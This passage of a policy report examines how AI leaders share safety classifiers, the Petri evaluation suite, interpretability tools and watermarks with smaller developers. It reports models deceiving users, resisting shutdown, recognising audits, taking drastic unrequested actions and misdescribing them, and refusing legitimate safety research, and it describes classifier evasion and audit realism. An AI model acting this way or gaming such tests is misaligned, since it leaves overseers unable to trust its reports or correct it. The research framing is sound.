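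OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* explains how to use the models. The developer writes a policy with four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rule, and a few borderline examples. The developer then sends the policy to the model with the text to classify. The model reasons through the policy, with low, medium or high effort, and returns a label. It can also name the rule that the text breaks and briefly explain the label. The developer decides what to do with the label, and can change the rules by editing the policy. OpenAI's early tests suggest that policies of 400 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) work best, though the model can handle about 10,000. Putting several policies in one prompt makes the model somewhat less accurate.

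The table gives the results from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). The first column of figures shows the share of texts that a model labeled correctly under several policies at once. The other two show F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful texts caught, on a moderation data set that OpenAI published in 2022 and on ToxicChat, a public set of queries to a chatbot.

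| Model | Correct under all policies | 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's in-house version) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (before safety training) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b (before safety training) | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

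The extra training helped most on the multi-policy test, although even the better released model got every label right less than half the time. OpenAI kept an unreleased version that scores about six points higher on that test, but the gap is two points or less on the two public sets. The smaller model does nearly as well as the larger one, so a challenger can use it to save computing power.

OpenAI ran all these tests itself and did not include Llama Guard or ShieldGemma. Qwen tested both and reported a score of 82.1 for the nine-billion-parameter ShieldGemma on the 2022 moderation set. Qwen and OpenAI used different settings, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but they give little reason to think that reasoning about a policy is always more accurate. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends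 training one for more complex risks. It also warns that the model's time and computing requirements make it hard to run on all of a platform's content.

### A small filter in front of a large classifier

Screening every conversation with a model as capable as the one it guards could double the cost of the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Leaders reduce this cost by screening in two stages. A small, cheap filter screens everything, and its operator sets it to flag nearly all harmful text, even if that means many false alarms. A large classifier then judges only the flagged text. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers to find text on the topic, which Safety Reasoner then reviews.

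Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much computing a safety classifier adds. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the company's first system added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. The successor, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, filters exchanges with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the internal activity of the model it guards. The model has already computed that activity to answer, so the probe needs almost no extra computing. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the large classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at roughly 1 percent for traffic on Claude Opus 4, which appears to be the company's latest published figure.

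OpenAI's safety reasoning has at times used much more, up to 16 percent of total computing in some launches before October 2025, because the company often starts with strict policies and heavy checking and relaxes them as it learns about the risks. Google DeepMind hasn't given a comparable share, but Kramár and colleagues found that a probe backed by Gemini 2.5 Flash made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though with wide error bars. These are all the companies' own figures, and they cover different risks, with Anthropic's 1 percent covering only protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

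A challenger can't simply copy the arrangement that needs the least computing, because it uses a probe, which depends on the internal activity of one particular model. A probe trained on Claude would be useless on a challenger's model. Leaders can share the method and the labelled data, and both papers describe how to train a probe. Kramár and colleagues present theirs as a case study for other frontier developers. A challenger that lacks the data or staff to train its own probe could put a small ordinary classifier in front of a large one, but Anthropic's version of this setup needed about eight times as much computing as its version with a probe.

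### A million requests

Computing is only part of the running cost. Suppose a challenger receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 90 percent of the harmful requests (its recall) and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

The classifier catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,000 harmless requests, or 9,990. Only 900 of its 10,890 flags, about 8 percent, are therefore correct. Such a low share is normal when a test looks for something rare, because a small error rate on a very large group can produce more flags than a high success rate on a small one.

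Someone has to review those flags. DeepInfra's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* lists the hosting company's price for Llama Guard 4 as $0.18 per million tokens. At that price, screening a million exchanges a day costs $360 if they average 2,000 tokens each. If a person spends one minute on each flag, the reviews take about 180 hours a day, or 23 people on eight-hour shifts. At $20 an hour, they would cost about $3,600 a day, ten times the computing bill. The exchange length, review time and wage are assumptions, but reviewers would remain the larger expense under most plausible alternatives. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* offers free software for managing such reviews, but the challenger still has to pay the reviewers.

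The challenger could do without reviewers by automatically refusing every flagged request. This would lower its running costs, but it would lose business by turning away 9,990 legitimate requests a day, a loss that counts under delay and refusals. The 100 requests the classifier misses would get through with or without reviewers.

Adding a filter improves the result if the large classifier is good. Suppose the filter catches 99 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. It then passes 50,940 requests, about a twentieth of the total, to the large classifier. If the large classifier catches 91 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones, the system still catches about 900 harmful requests but wrongly flags only 500 harmless ones. About 64 percent of its flags are now correct, and three reviewers can handle them. This estimate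 is optimistic, because the harmless requests that the filter wrongly flags are probably harder than average for the large classifier too.

Anthropic's production system does better than the single classifier in this example, flagging 0.05 percent of all traffic, or 500 requests per million. Anthropic calls that an 87 percent drop from its first system, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. But Cunningham and colleagues also measured a later build of the older design, which refused only 0.073 percent. Much of the improvement therefore came before the new architecture. Under the earlier decision rule, any free classifier lowers T, but it must be accurate to keep R and D low as well.

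### Choices for the releaser

A licence can discourage the companies a release is meant to help. Anyone may use gpt-oss-safeguard commercially without asking OpenAI. To download Llama Guard 4, a developer must give Meta its details and accept Meta's licence. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate agreement. Developers that distribute products containing the classifier must display "Built with Llama". Anyone who uses its outputs to improve a model and then distributes that model must start the model's name with "Llama". On a plain reading, a challenger would have to use this competitor's brand even if it had only used Llama Guard to clean the model's training data.

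A challenger can rely on a classifier only if it works well in the languages its users speak. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, although nearly half its training data is in Chinese or English and Qwen produced some of the rest by machine translation. OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard's scores on general-knowledge exam questions in 14 languages. At high reasoning effort, the larger model scored 85.3 percent in Spanish and 60.2 percent in Yoruba. OpenAI cautions that these scores don't directly measure how well the model classifies content, so a challenger with Yoruba-speaking users would have to run its own tests.

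A challenger using a model that reads policies must also write those policies. In March 2026 OpenAI published ready-made policies for services with teenage users, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). They cover six areas: graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. The outside organisations Common Sense Media and everyone.ai advised on them. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and says they don't contain everything in its internal ones. They still save a small developer work that would need specialists it may not employ. A similar set for dangerous biology would probably save more work, because the necessary expertise is scarcer, but no leader appears to have published one.

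Classifiers also need maintenance. Within about a year of Anthropic's first system, Cunningham and colleagues found two broad classes of attack that could evade it. A challenger that installs a free classifier and never updates it will be exposed to attacks developed later, and one that relies on a competitor for updates may worry that the updates will stop.

A neutral host can ease that worry. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a nonprofit with $27 million in funding, according to McKay, in *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. It tested gpt-oss-safeguard before release, helped write the guide, and runs a forum where users report problems and share policies. François (2025), in *ROOST in Review*, adds that ROOST has revived abandoned safety projects and set up a committee of technical leaders from different organisations to guide its designs.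 In *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, ROOST promises that nobody can ever withdraw gpt-oss-safeguard. That is true of the copies people already have, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will maintain them, and future versions still depend on OpenAI.

### The classifiers that leaders keep

The free classifiers cover everyday harms better than the catastrophic ones that the European Code singles out. Llama Guard 4 has a single category for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons, and lists hacking as one of several non-violent crimes. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard without any additional biological or cybersecurity data. OpenAI's examples of how to use it include finding posts about cheating on a gaming forum and fake reviews on a review site.

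For the gravest risks, leaders have mostly published their methods but not their trained classifiers. Anthropic has described its weapons classifiers in detail, and Google DeepMind has done the same for the probes that detect cyber misuse in Gemini, but neither appears to have released the classifiers or the data behind them. A challenger can give gpt-oss-safeguard its own biology policy, but it needs one expert to write the policy and another to check the results. Cyber misuse is also difficult to detect because, as Kramár and colleagues explain, harmful requests closely resemble the everyday work of people who defend computer systems.

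No leader seems to have explained publicly why it keeps these classifiers private, but there is a familiar security argument. People who probe a live service leave a record, and the company can close their accounts. With their own copy of the classifier, they could practise unobserved and then use whatever works on the real service. If several developers used the same classifier, one weakness could expose all of them. Readers might also learn from the detailed policy and training examples which knowledge is most dangerous.

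Critics of secrecy reply that it only delays attackers, since anybody can test a public service through ordinary use, and that outsiders who can examine a tool find faults its owner missed. ROOST argues on similar grounds that closed systems concentrate risk. Secrecy also doesn't protect services that lack a good classifier, and an attacker can choose the least protected one. This matters less when a challenger's model is too weak to help with a weapon, because a poor filter then does little extra harm, but the case for sharing grows as challengers catch up.

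Anthropic's tests give some support to both sides. Its testers made about 198,000 attempts against the production system and found one serious weakness, so outsiders can study a classifier without having a copy. But experts working outside the bounty programme found ways to defeat an earlier version across a whole range of questions, using automated tools and substantial effort. Keeping that version private did not stop them, though publishing it might have made their work easier.

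A leader could also share a sensitive classifier without publishing it. It could give copies to a few vetted developers, which would make the classifier a club good, or host it as a paid or free service. OpenAI already offers classifiers for everyday harms through its online Moderation API. A hosted biology classifier would be harder to study in private, but challengers would have to send their users' conversations to a competitor.

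### Challengers' own classifiers

Companies other than the leaders also release free classifiers. Alibaba released Qwen3Guard in 2025 under the same permissive licence as gpt-oss-safeguard, in three sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One version judges a complete prompt or answer, while another checks an answer word by word as the model writes it, so that a developer can stop the answer midway. Both label text as safe, unsafe or "controversial", which covers text that some services would allow and others would not. Qwen trained a strict classifier and a lenient one, and marked the examples on which they disagreed as controversial. A developer can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

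In Qwen's tests on seven sets of English prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard averaged an F1 score of 90.0, against 75.9 for Llama Guard 4 and 70.0 for the largest ShieldGemma. That average takes the better of Qwen3Guard's two modes on each set, a choice the other classifiers didn't have. With either mode alone, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, another open classifier. The smallest Qwen3Guard averages about 85 on the same basis, well above Llama Guard 4, which is about twenty times its size. Qwen chose the tests, but if other tests give similar results, a challenger has given away a general classifier that is better and cheaper to run than Meta's or Google's.

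A release can also help a challenger indirectly. Qwen measured its classifier on seven test sets, one of which was the moderation data that OpenAI published in 2022. But Qwen wrote its own policy, which has no separate category for biological weapons and includes one for "politically sensitive topics", defined as false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. A company can therefore adopt screening without sharing the leaders' view of what most needs it.

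Classifiers have a more basic limit for developers of open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the classifier. Such a developer can instead use the classifier during training. In Qwen's experiment, feedback from Qwen3Guard made a chat model considerably safer while preserving its overall helpfulness. The challenger pays for the computing once, and downloaded copies of the model keep the safety gains, although users can weaken them by retraining the model.

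### Who uses the shared classifiers

Download counts for these classifiers differ widely but are hardly comparable as measures of interest. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, showed 5,595 monthly downloads for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard in late August 2026. In June it had shown 1,334,225 for the smallest model from Qwen, which is about 200 times smaller and runs on far cheaper hardware. Automated systems may also download the same file repeatedly. The counts don't identify the users or measure whether a classifier ever changed a decision.

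Most of the named users are not challengers. OpenAI's early testers included SafetyKit, Tomoro and the chat platform Discord. Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026) reports that participants in a child-safety hackathon tried gpt-oss-safeguard with OpenAI's help. Researchers use the free classifiers to measure model safety. *SalamahBench* (2026), for example, used the largest Qwen3Guard in a study of how safely Arabic language models behave.

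The best evidence of daily use comes from a different kind of tool, Osprey, which is Discord's system for investigating harmful activity. Discord gave it to ROOST, which reports that the social network Bluesky now runs more than 45 million events a day through it, with over 100,000 automatic enforcement actions. Companies will evidently build free safety software into their operations when it solves a problem they already have. But Bluesky is moderating users' posts, not deciding whether to release a model. No challenger appears to have said publicly that a leader's free classifier led it to delay, restrict or change a release.

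## Releasing evaluation suites and interpretability tools

An evaluation suite is a set of tests with the software to run and score them. Developers can use one before launch, while they can still delay the release or retrain the model, whereas a classifier screens requests once the model is on sale. A free suite could therefore affect a challenger's release decisions more directly than a free classifier. One of the best documented suites is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. Petri tests how a model tends to behave, for example whether it deceives users or resists being shut down. It doesn't measure whether the model can plan a cyberattack or design a pathogen.

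### An auditor, a target and a judge

Petri uses three models: the target, which is the model under test, the auditor, which plays everyone the target deals with, and the judge, which scores the transcript. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* follows one test from start to finish. The test begins with a "seed", a short written instruction, which here tells the auditor to play a user who is entering a manic episode without realising it.

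1. The auditor plans the scene and writes the target's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. It can also give the target tools, such as a file reader, but the tools are fake and the auditor makes up their results.
2. The auditor sends the first message, in which the user has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada.
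3. The target answers, the auditor responds, and the exchange continues for up to 30 turns.
4. If the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try a milder request, such as help with a spontaneous road trip. The target keeps no memory of the abandoned branch.
5. The judge reads the whole transcript and gives it a score from 1 to 10 on each of 38 dimensions, citing the messages that support each score. Some dimensions rate the test itself, for instance whether the auditor staged a valid scene.

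Sharing these tools mostly saves engineering time. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an experiment on whether models rely on their written reasoning. Researchers took more than an afternoon to build it from scratch and about 15 minutes to recreate it with Petri. Anthropic itself built Petri on Inspect, free open-source software for running evaluations that already connected to most companies' models. Inspect came from the UK AI Security Institute, so a government body had paid for part of what Anthropic gave away.

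### What the first study found

Anthropic's researchers tested 14 models on 111 seeds. Five models each served as both auditor and judge, so each target produced 555 transcripts and received 2,775 scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results, with Sonnet scoring slightly better on overall misaligned behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, deceived users at the most worrying rates.

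Some models also tried to report their fictional employers to outsiders. They did so more often when their instructions gave them more independence and when the company's leaders were involved in the wrongdoing. But Anthropic found that models sometimes reported conduct the scenario described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. The researchers noticed this pattern by reading transcripts, and a developer that looked only at average scores would have missed it.

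A company invites suspicion when its test ranks its own model first, so using several judges was a sensible precaution. It also revealed a bias in a competitor's model, GPT-5, which rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did. Sonnet 4.5's scores may still be too good, because it often speculated that it was being tested. The results for Kimi K2 are also uncertain, because the researchers reached it through an outside hosting service, where it often got the format for using tools wrong.

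Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, bringing the total to 181, and tested newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, while Grok 4 stood out for taking drastic steps nobody had requested and then misdescribing them when asked. Anyone with access to a model can run such tests, so a challenger's model may get a public score even if the challenger doesn't use Petri. That could slightly raise the benefit of compliance for a company whose customers read the comparisons.

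### A new owner and two other suites

In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said the move would keep Petri independent of any AI developer, so that others would see its results as neutral. It also means challengers no longer have to rely on a competitor for updates. Version 3.0, released at the same time, separates the auditor from the target so that users can change either one, and adds a more realistic way to test coding assistants. The UK institute's red team now works on Petri with Meridian.

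Version 3.0 also includes Bloom, another of Anthropic's free tools. Bloom generates scenarios from a user's description of a behaviour, such as sycophancy, whereas Petri users write their own. Bloom suits a challenger that wants to measure one problem in depth but has nobody to write them. Different settings produce different tests, so Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* tells users to publish their full configuration with any result.

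AILuminate, from MLCommons, is closer to a conventional exam. Its first full version, released in December 2024, sends a model thousands of single prompts in 12 categories of harm, such as violent crime and suicide. It gives the model one of five grades, from poor to excellent, based mainly on how often the model breaks the rules compared with a set of reference models. A customer can understand one grade more easily than 38 scores, but learns little from it about how the model behaves over a long task with access to files and email.

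### The cost of a run

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* warns that the full set of tests typically takes a few hours and a "non-trivial" sum in model fees, but gives no figure. The best published figures are in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026). With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as auditor, each test cost between $0.83 and $1.53, depending on the target. At those prices, running one test for each of the 181 seeds would cost between $150 and $280.

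That excludes the judge. Ahlqvist and colleagues estimate that judging costs 20 to 50 cents each time a judge reads a transcript, which suggests a total of roughly $190 to $370 for one full run. This is probably an underestimate, because they switched off rollbacks to simplify their measurements.

One run may not be enough, since the auditor improvises and scores vary. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *When No Benchmark Exists*, using their own similar tool, SimpleAudit. For models with normal safety training, the score from one run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100. With nine runs, the difference fell to 0.9 points. Ten full runs of Petri would cost between about $1,900 and $3,700. That is around one percent of The Future Society's estimate for the internal evaluation of a small general-purpose model, which was roughly €360,000,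 mostly for people.

Most of these fees would go to the leaders. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* advises using the strongest available model as judge and a strong one as auditor, and its examples use Claude for both. Meridian also warns that companies may block accounts that send too many harmful requests, so a challenger could lose access to the models it needs for audits even if it runs the audits as intended.

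A challenger can instead run open-weight models on its own computers, provided the models are large enough. In Gautam and colleagues' tests, a judge with four billion parameters passed or played down 44 percent of the failures that GPT-5 rated as serious. Judges with 35 billion and 122 billion parameters missed about 10 percent, not far above the 4 percent rate at which GPT-5 disagreed with itself on a second reading. The choice of auditor changed the comparisons between models more than the choice of judge did, so saving money on the auditor may do more damage.

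### What the challenger must still provide

Petri covers only part of what safety norms require. Of the four risks in the European Code, it bears most directly on loss of control. Testing whether a model will help with weapons or cyberattacks still requires specialists, and Anthropic warns that the auditor may be unable to simulate complex software or specialised fields. Judge models can also refuse to rate transcripts. Claude Opus 5 refused to rate 126 of 893 for Ahlqvist and colleagues, mostly ones about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

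A score on a dangerous skill means little without a human baseline, the result that people get on the same tasks. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) found that expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent. Without the experts' result, a developer might have seen 43.8 percent as reassuringly low.

Human baselines take a lot of skilled labour to collect. For its *HCAST* suite of software tasks (2025), the evaluation nonprofit METR collected 563 attempts by people, which took more than 1,500 hours, or more than $150,000 in pay at an assumed $100 an hour. Every developer that uses the same tasks can use a published baseline for free, so a leader that releases tests without one leaves out an expensive part that it could easily share. Petri, for example, doesn't come with data on how people would behave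 in its scenarios.

Petri also doesn't include a rule for what to do about a bad result. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their level depends on how many seeds provoke a given behaviour. If 181 tests drawn at random from real use produced no serious failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Petri's seeds aren't a random sample of real use, so a challenger with a perfect result couldn't claim even that limit.

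Comparing models doesn't always yield a decision either. When Gautam and colleagues compared two models for a Norwegian public agency, which one was safer depended on the category of question and on whether they looked at average scores or the worst failures. Someone at the company has to decide in advance which failures would delay a launch.

xAI has written a rule based on another organisation's public test. Its risk management framework of August 2025 allows a release if the model lies in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The test came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. This is a case of a shared test entering a company's release policy. It is also a warning, since xAI chose a limit that a model could meet while lying in 49 percent of the test's cases.

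### Learning the test

Publishing a test makes it easier to cheat, and a developer that trains on large amounts of web text may include the questions and answers without knowing it. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested models on new problems written to match a popular public set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, although the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

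Petri's auditor improvises, so memorising old transcripts wouldn't help a model much. But a challenger could train its model on thousands of conversations generated from Petri's seeds until its scores improved. The model might then behave better only in scenarios that resemble the seeds.

MLCommons deals with this by keeping half of AILuminate's 24,000 prompts secret and using them for the official grades. Developers can practise on the other half. The drawback is that only the holder of a secret test can run it, so a challenger must apply to MLCommons for a grade and can't examine the questions it did badly on. This makes the hidden half a club good, while the practice half is close to a public good.

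Public tests can contain mistakes. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI auditor that checks for faulty tasks at an average cost of about 60 cents per task, or $200 to $400 for a set of 500. A leader could easily afford to run this check before publishing a test, so that challengers don't each have to repeat it.

A safety test can also fail in a less obvious way, by mostly measuring how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave many models a range of ordinary capability tests, combined each model's results into one score, and checked how closely safety scores followed it. For some well-known tests of truthfulness and moral judgement, the correlation was around 0.8. A challenger could improve its score on such a test by training a larger model, without doing any safety work.

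### Recognising the test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better during the test. Petri's early auditors made the difference easy to spot. They used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in messages to chatbots, and some scenarios had dates that a recent model could recognise as past. Kirk and colleagues, testing for the UK institute, found that some models voiced suspicion in 17 to 21 percent of audits.

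A target's unspoken suspicion that it is being audited is harder to detect. Researchers estimate it by showing the target two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asking which is more realistic. If the target couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the audit half the time. Ahlqvist and colleagues used this measure to test two improvements. In the first, critique refinement, the auditor drafts several versions of each message, a copy of the target criticises them, and the auditor sends the version that another copy judges most realistic. The second, Dish, tests the target inside a real coding product such as Claude Code, with the product's own instructions and tools.

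The table shows how often each target picked the audit as more realistic. The two columns on the right cover only coding scenarios.

| Target | Ordinary Petri | Critique refinement | Ordinary Petri, coding | Dish, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

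Both methods helped, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still recognised nearly every audit. Critique refinement is much more expensive, at $19 to $34 per test, or about $3,500 to $6,100 for all 181 seeds before judging costs. Some of the added realism came from tests drifting from what the seed was meant to test, particularly with GPT-5.5.

Weaker models are worse at spotting the difference. In a related experiment with a different auditor, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the ordinary audit 66 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 percent for Opus 4.7. If that pattern extends to other companies' models, a challenger well behind the frontier can get useful results from the cheap version of Petri and will need the expensive one only as it catches up.

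More realistic audits can make a model look worse or better. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests more often when the auditor hid them in routine work. GPT-5.5 misbehaved less, partly because the realistic audits no longer provoked it into steps such as emailing a regulator. Google DeepMind built a similar tool for Gemini, called Gram, and found that more realistic settings with fewer nudges reduced measured sabotage almost to zero. A crude test can therefore create false confidence or cause a needless delay that hurts a challenger.

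Other fixes borrow material from real use. Anthropic gave the auditor a library of genuine system prompts, tools and code, which raised the share of coding audits that were judged more realistic from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts each test partway through a real work session, so only the later part is artificial. OpenAI has replayed the openings of users' past conversations, with identifying details removed, to see how a new model would continue them. A new entrant has few conversations to replay, and leading developers cannot publish their users' private ones, so sharing the software gives it only part of this method.

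### Looking inside a model

Interpretability tools are software or trained components for examining what a model's internal activity represents. They might eventually reveal when a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. The most widely shared kind is the sparse autoencoder, which is designed to translate internal activity into recognisable concepts.

As a model reads each word, every layer produces a list of numbers. For Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. A single entry rarely stands for one concept, because the model uses overlapping combinations of entries to represent far more concepts than it has entries. To separate them, researchers take these steps:

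1. They run the model on billions of words and record the lists from one layer.
2. They train a small network to describe each list x as a sum of patterns from a much larger dictionary, with perhaps 16,000 patterns or "features". Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λn, where x̂ is the reconstructed list, n is the number of features used and λ is the penalty for using another one. The penalty forces the network to describe each list with only a few features.
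3. They find the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and a person or a language model gives the feature a label.
4. They check the label by strengthening or suppressing the feature and watching what changes.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet this way. When they strengthened a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began claiming to be the bridge.

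Researchers use circuit tracing to try to work out how a model's active features produce its answer to a single prompt, which a list of those features doesn't show. They replace some of the model's components with substitutes, called transcoders, that do nearly the same calculation using labelled features. They run the prompt, add corrections wherever the substitutes differ from the original, and calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the next word. Removing the weakest links leaves a diagram of the main steps. They then suppress a feature in the original model to check whether the answer changes as they would expect from the diagram.

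Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. In its diagram, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the method is far from a routine safety check.

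### What the releases contain

Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope in July 2024. It contains more than 400 sparse autoencoders with over 30 million features in total, covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third. Lieberum and colleagues report that making it took more than 20 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of storage.

Those quantities allow a rough estimate of what the release saves. A fifth of GPT-3's training is about 6 × 10²² operations, or about 44,000 hours on an H100 processor running at 40 percent of its maximum speed. At $2.50 an hour, that would cost about $110,000. Storing all 20 pebibytes at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte per month would cost about $450,000 a month. Unlike a company training frontier models, a university group could hardly afford that.

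Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to make it and trained over a trillion parameters in total. The release includes transcoders, which let outsiders trace circuits as well as look up features.

Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme built a circuit-tracing library with the research group Decode Research, and Anthropic released it in May 2025. It works on open-weight models, initially Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. Decode Research also runs Neuronpedia, a free website where people can search the features in Gemma Scope, read their labels and generate circuit diagrams without programming. Neuronpedia's code has been open source since 2025, so another host could take over if the site closed.

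These releases help challengers less than their size suggests, because a sparse autoencoder works only on the model it was trained on. A challenger that builds on Gemma can use Gemma Scope, with some loss of accuracy after it retrains the model. A challenger with its own architecture gets the method, the code and a good example, but still has to pay for the computing and storage needed to train its own autoencoders. Researchers benefit most, including people whom challengers might later hire.

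### Little demand from safety norms

No major safety norm yet requires developers to use interpretability tools. Under the European Code, signatories are expected to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers. Interpretability might one day help with this, but developers can comply by testing behaviour alone. California's law doesn't require interpretability either. Sharing interpretability tools therefore lowers the cost of work that challengers aren't required to do.

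Leaders have used such methods in their own release assessments. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic looked for internal features linked to recognising tests and found that suppressing some of them made the model misbehave somewhat more often. This supported the suspicion that the model behaved well partly because it knew it was being tested. There seems to be no public example of a challenger using Gemma Scope, circuit tracing or Neuronpedia to decide whether to release a model.

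The evidence on how useful interpretability tools are gives challengers little reason to start using them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that sparse autoencoders were worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests, and made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Anthropic later gave an AI investigator 13 sets of tools for uncovering hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. The investigator did best with tools that only sent prompts to the models and read their answers, though tools for examining the models' internals sometimes helped.

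Petri has more users. Anthropic, a leader, has applied it to every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK government's institute made it a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports that in one round of those tests, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. A challenger may well run Petri privately, but no well-documented use shows one changing a launch because of it.

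### Helping capabilities along the way

Some critics worry that publishing these tools also helps developers build stronger models. A better understanding of how models work could suggest better designs, and a good test gives engineers a target. If they are right, a leader that shares its tools could lower a challenger's safety costs but also speed up the race.

One example from interpretability began in 2022, when Anthropic's researchers described induction heads, components that let a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues, in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used a test based on that finding to diagnose why a rival type of model was worse at language. They designed a new component to fix the weakness, and a small hybrid model with it predicted text better than a standard model of the same size.

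In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, an evaluation suite of 500 software problems that it had developed partly to track the risk of models acting autonomously. Developers soon began to advertise their scores on it when they launched new models, so a test intended to warn of a dangerous skill also helped to sell it. Coding is so profitable, though, that companies would surely have found another target without it.

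Defenders reply that the tools released so far have been of little use for improving models. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering a model towards a given concept and found that asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than using sparse autoencoders. The negative results from Google DeepMind also support their claim. The defence is slightly awkward, because the tools' weakness limits their value for safety too. If interpretability improves enough to reveal hidden goals reliably, it may also become more useful to engineers who want to fix a model's reasoning.

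The reply is stronger for tests of misconduct. Training a model to do well on Petri makes it lie less and cooperate less with criminals, which may please customers but doesn't make it much better at mathematics or chip design. The risk is higher for tests that reward skill at difficult tasks. Before publishing a suite, a leader can estimate that risk with the method in *Safetywashing*, which measures how closely scores correlate with general capability across existing models. If the correlation is strong, the leader could share the suite with evaluators and vetted developers, and publish only a few sample tasks.

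## Releasing a watermark

A watermark is a statistical mark placed in generated content so that a detector can recognise its source. It only helps people find out afterwards that a text or image came from a model, while classifiers and test suites can help stop a model from giving a harmful answer. Marking costs a developer very little, but one developer's mark is of limited use unless others mark their output too. The best documented watermark is SynthID, which Google DeepMind introduced for images in 2023. The company released the code for the text version in October 2024, as Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reported.

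### A tournament between words

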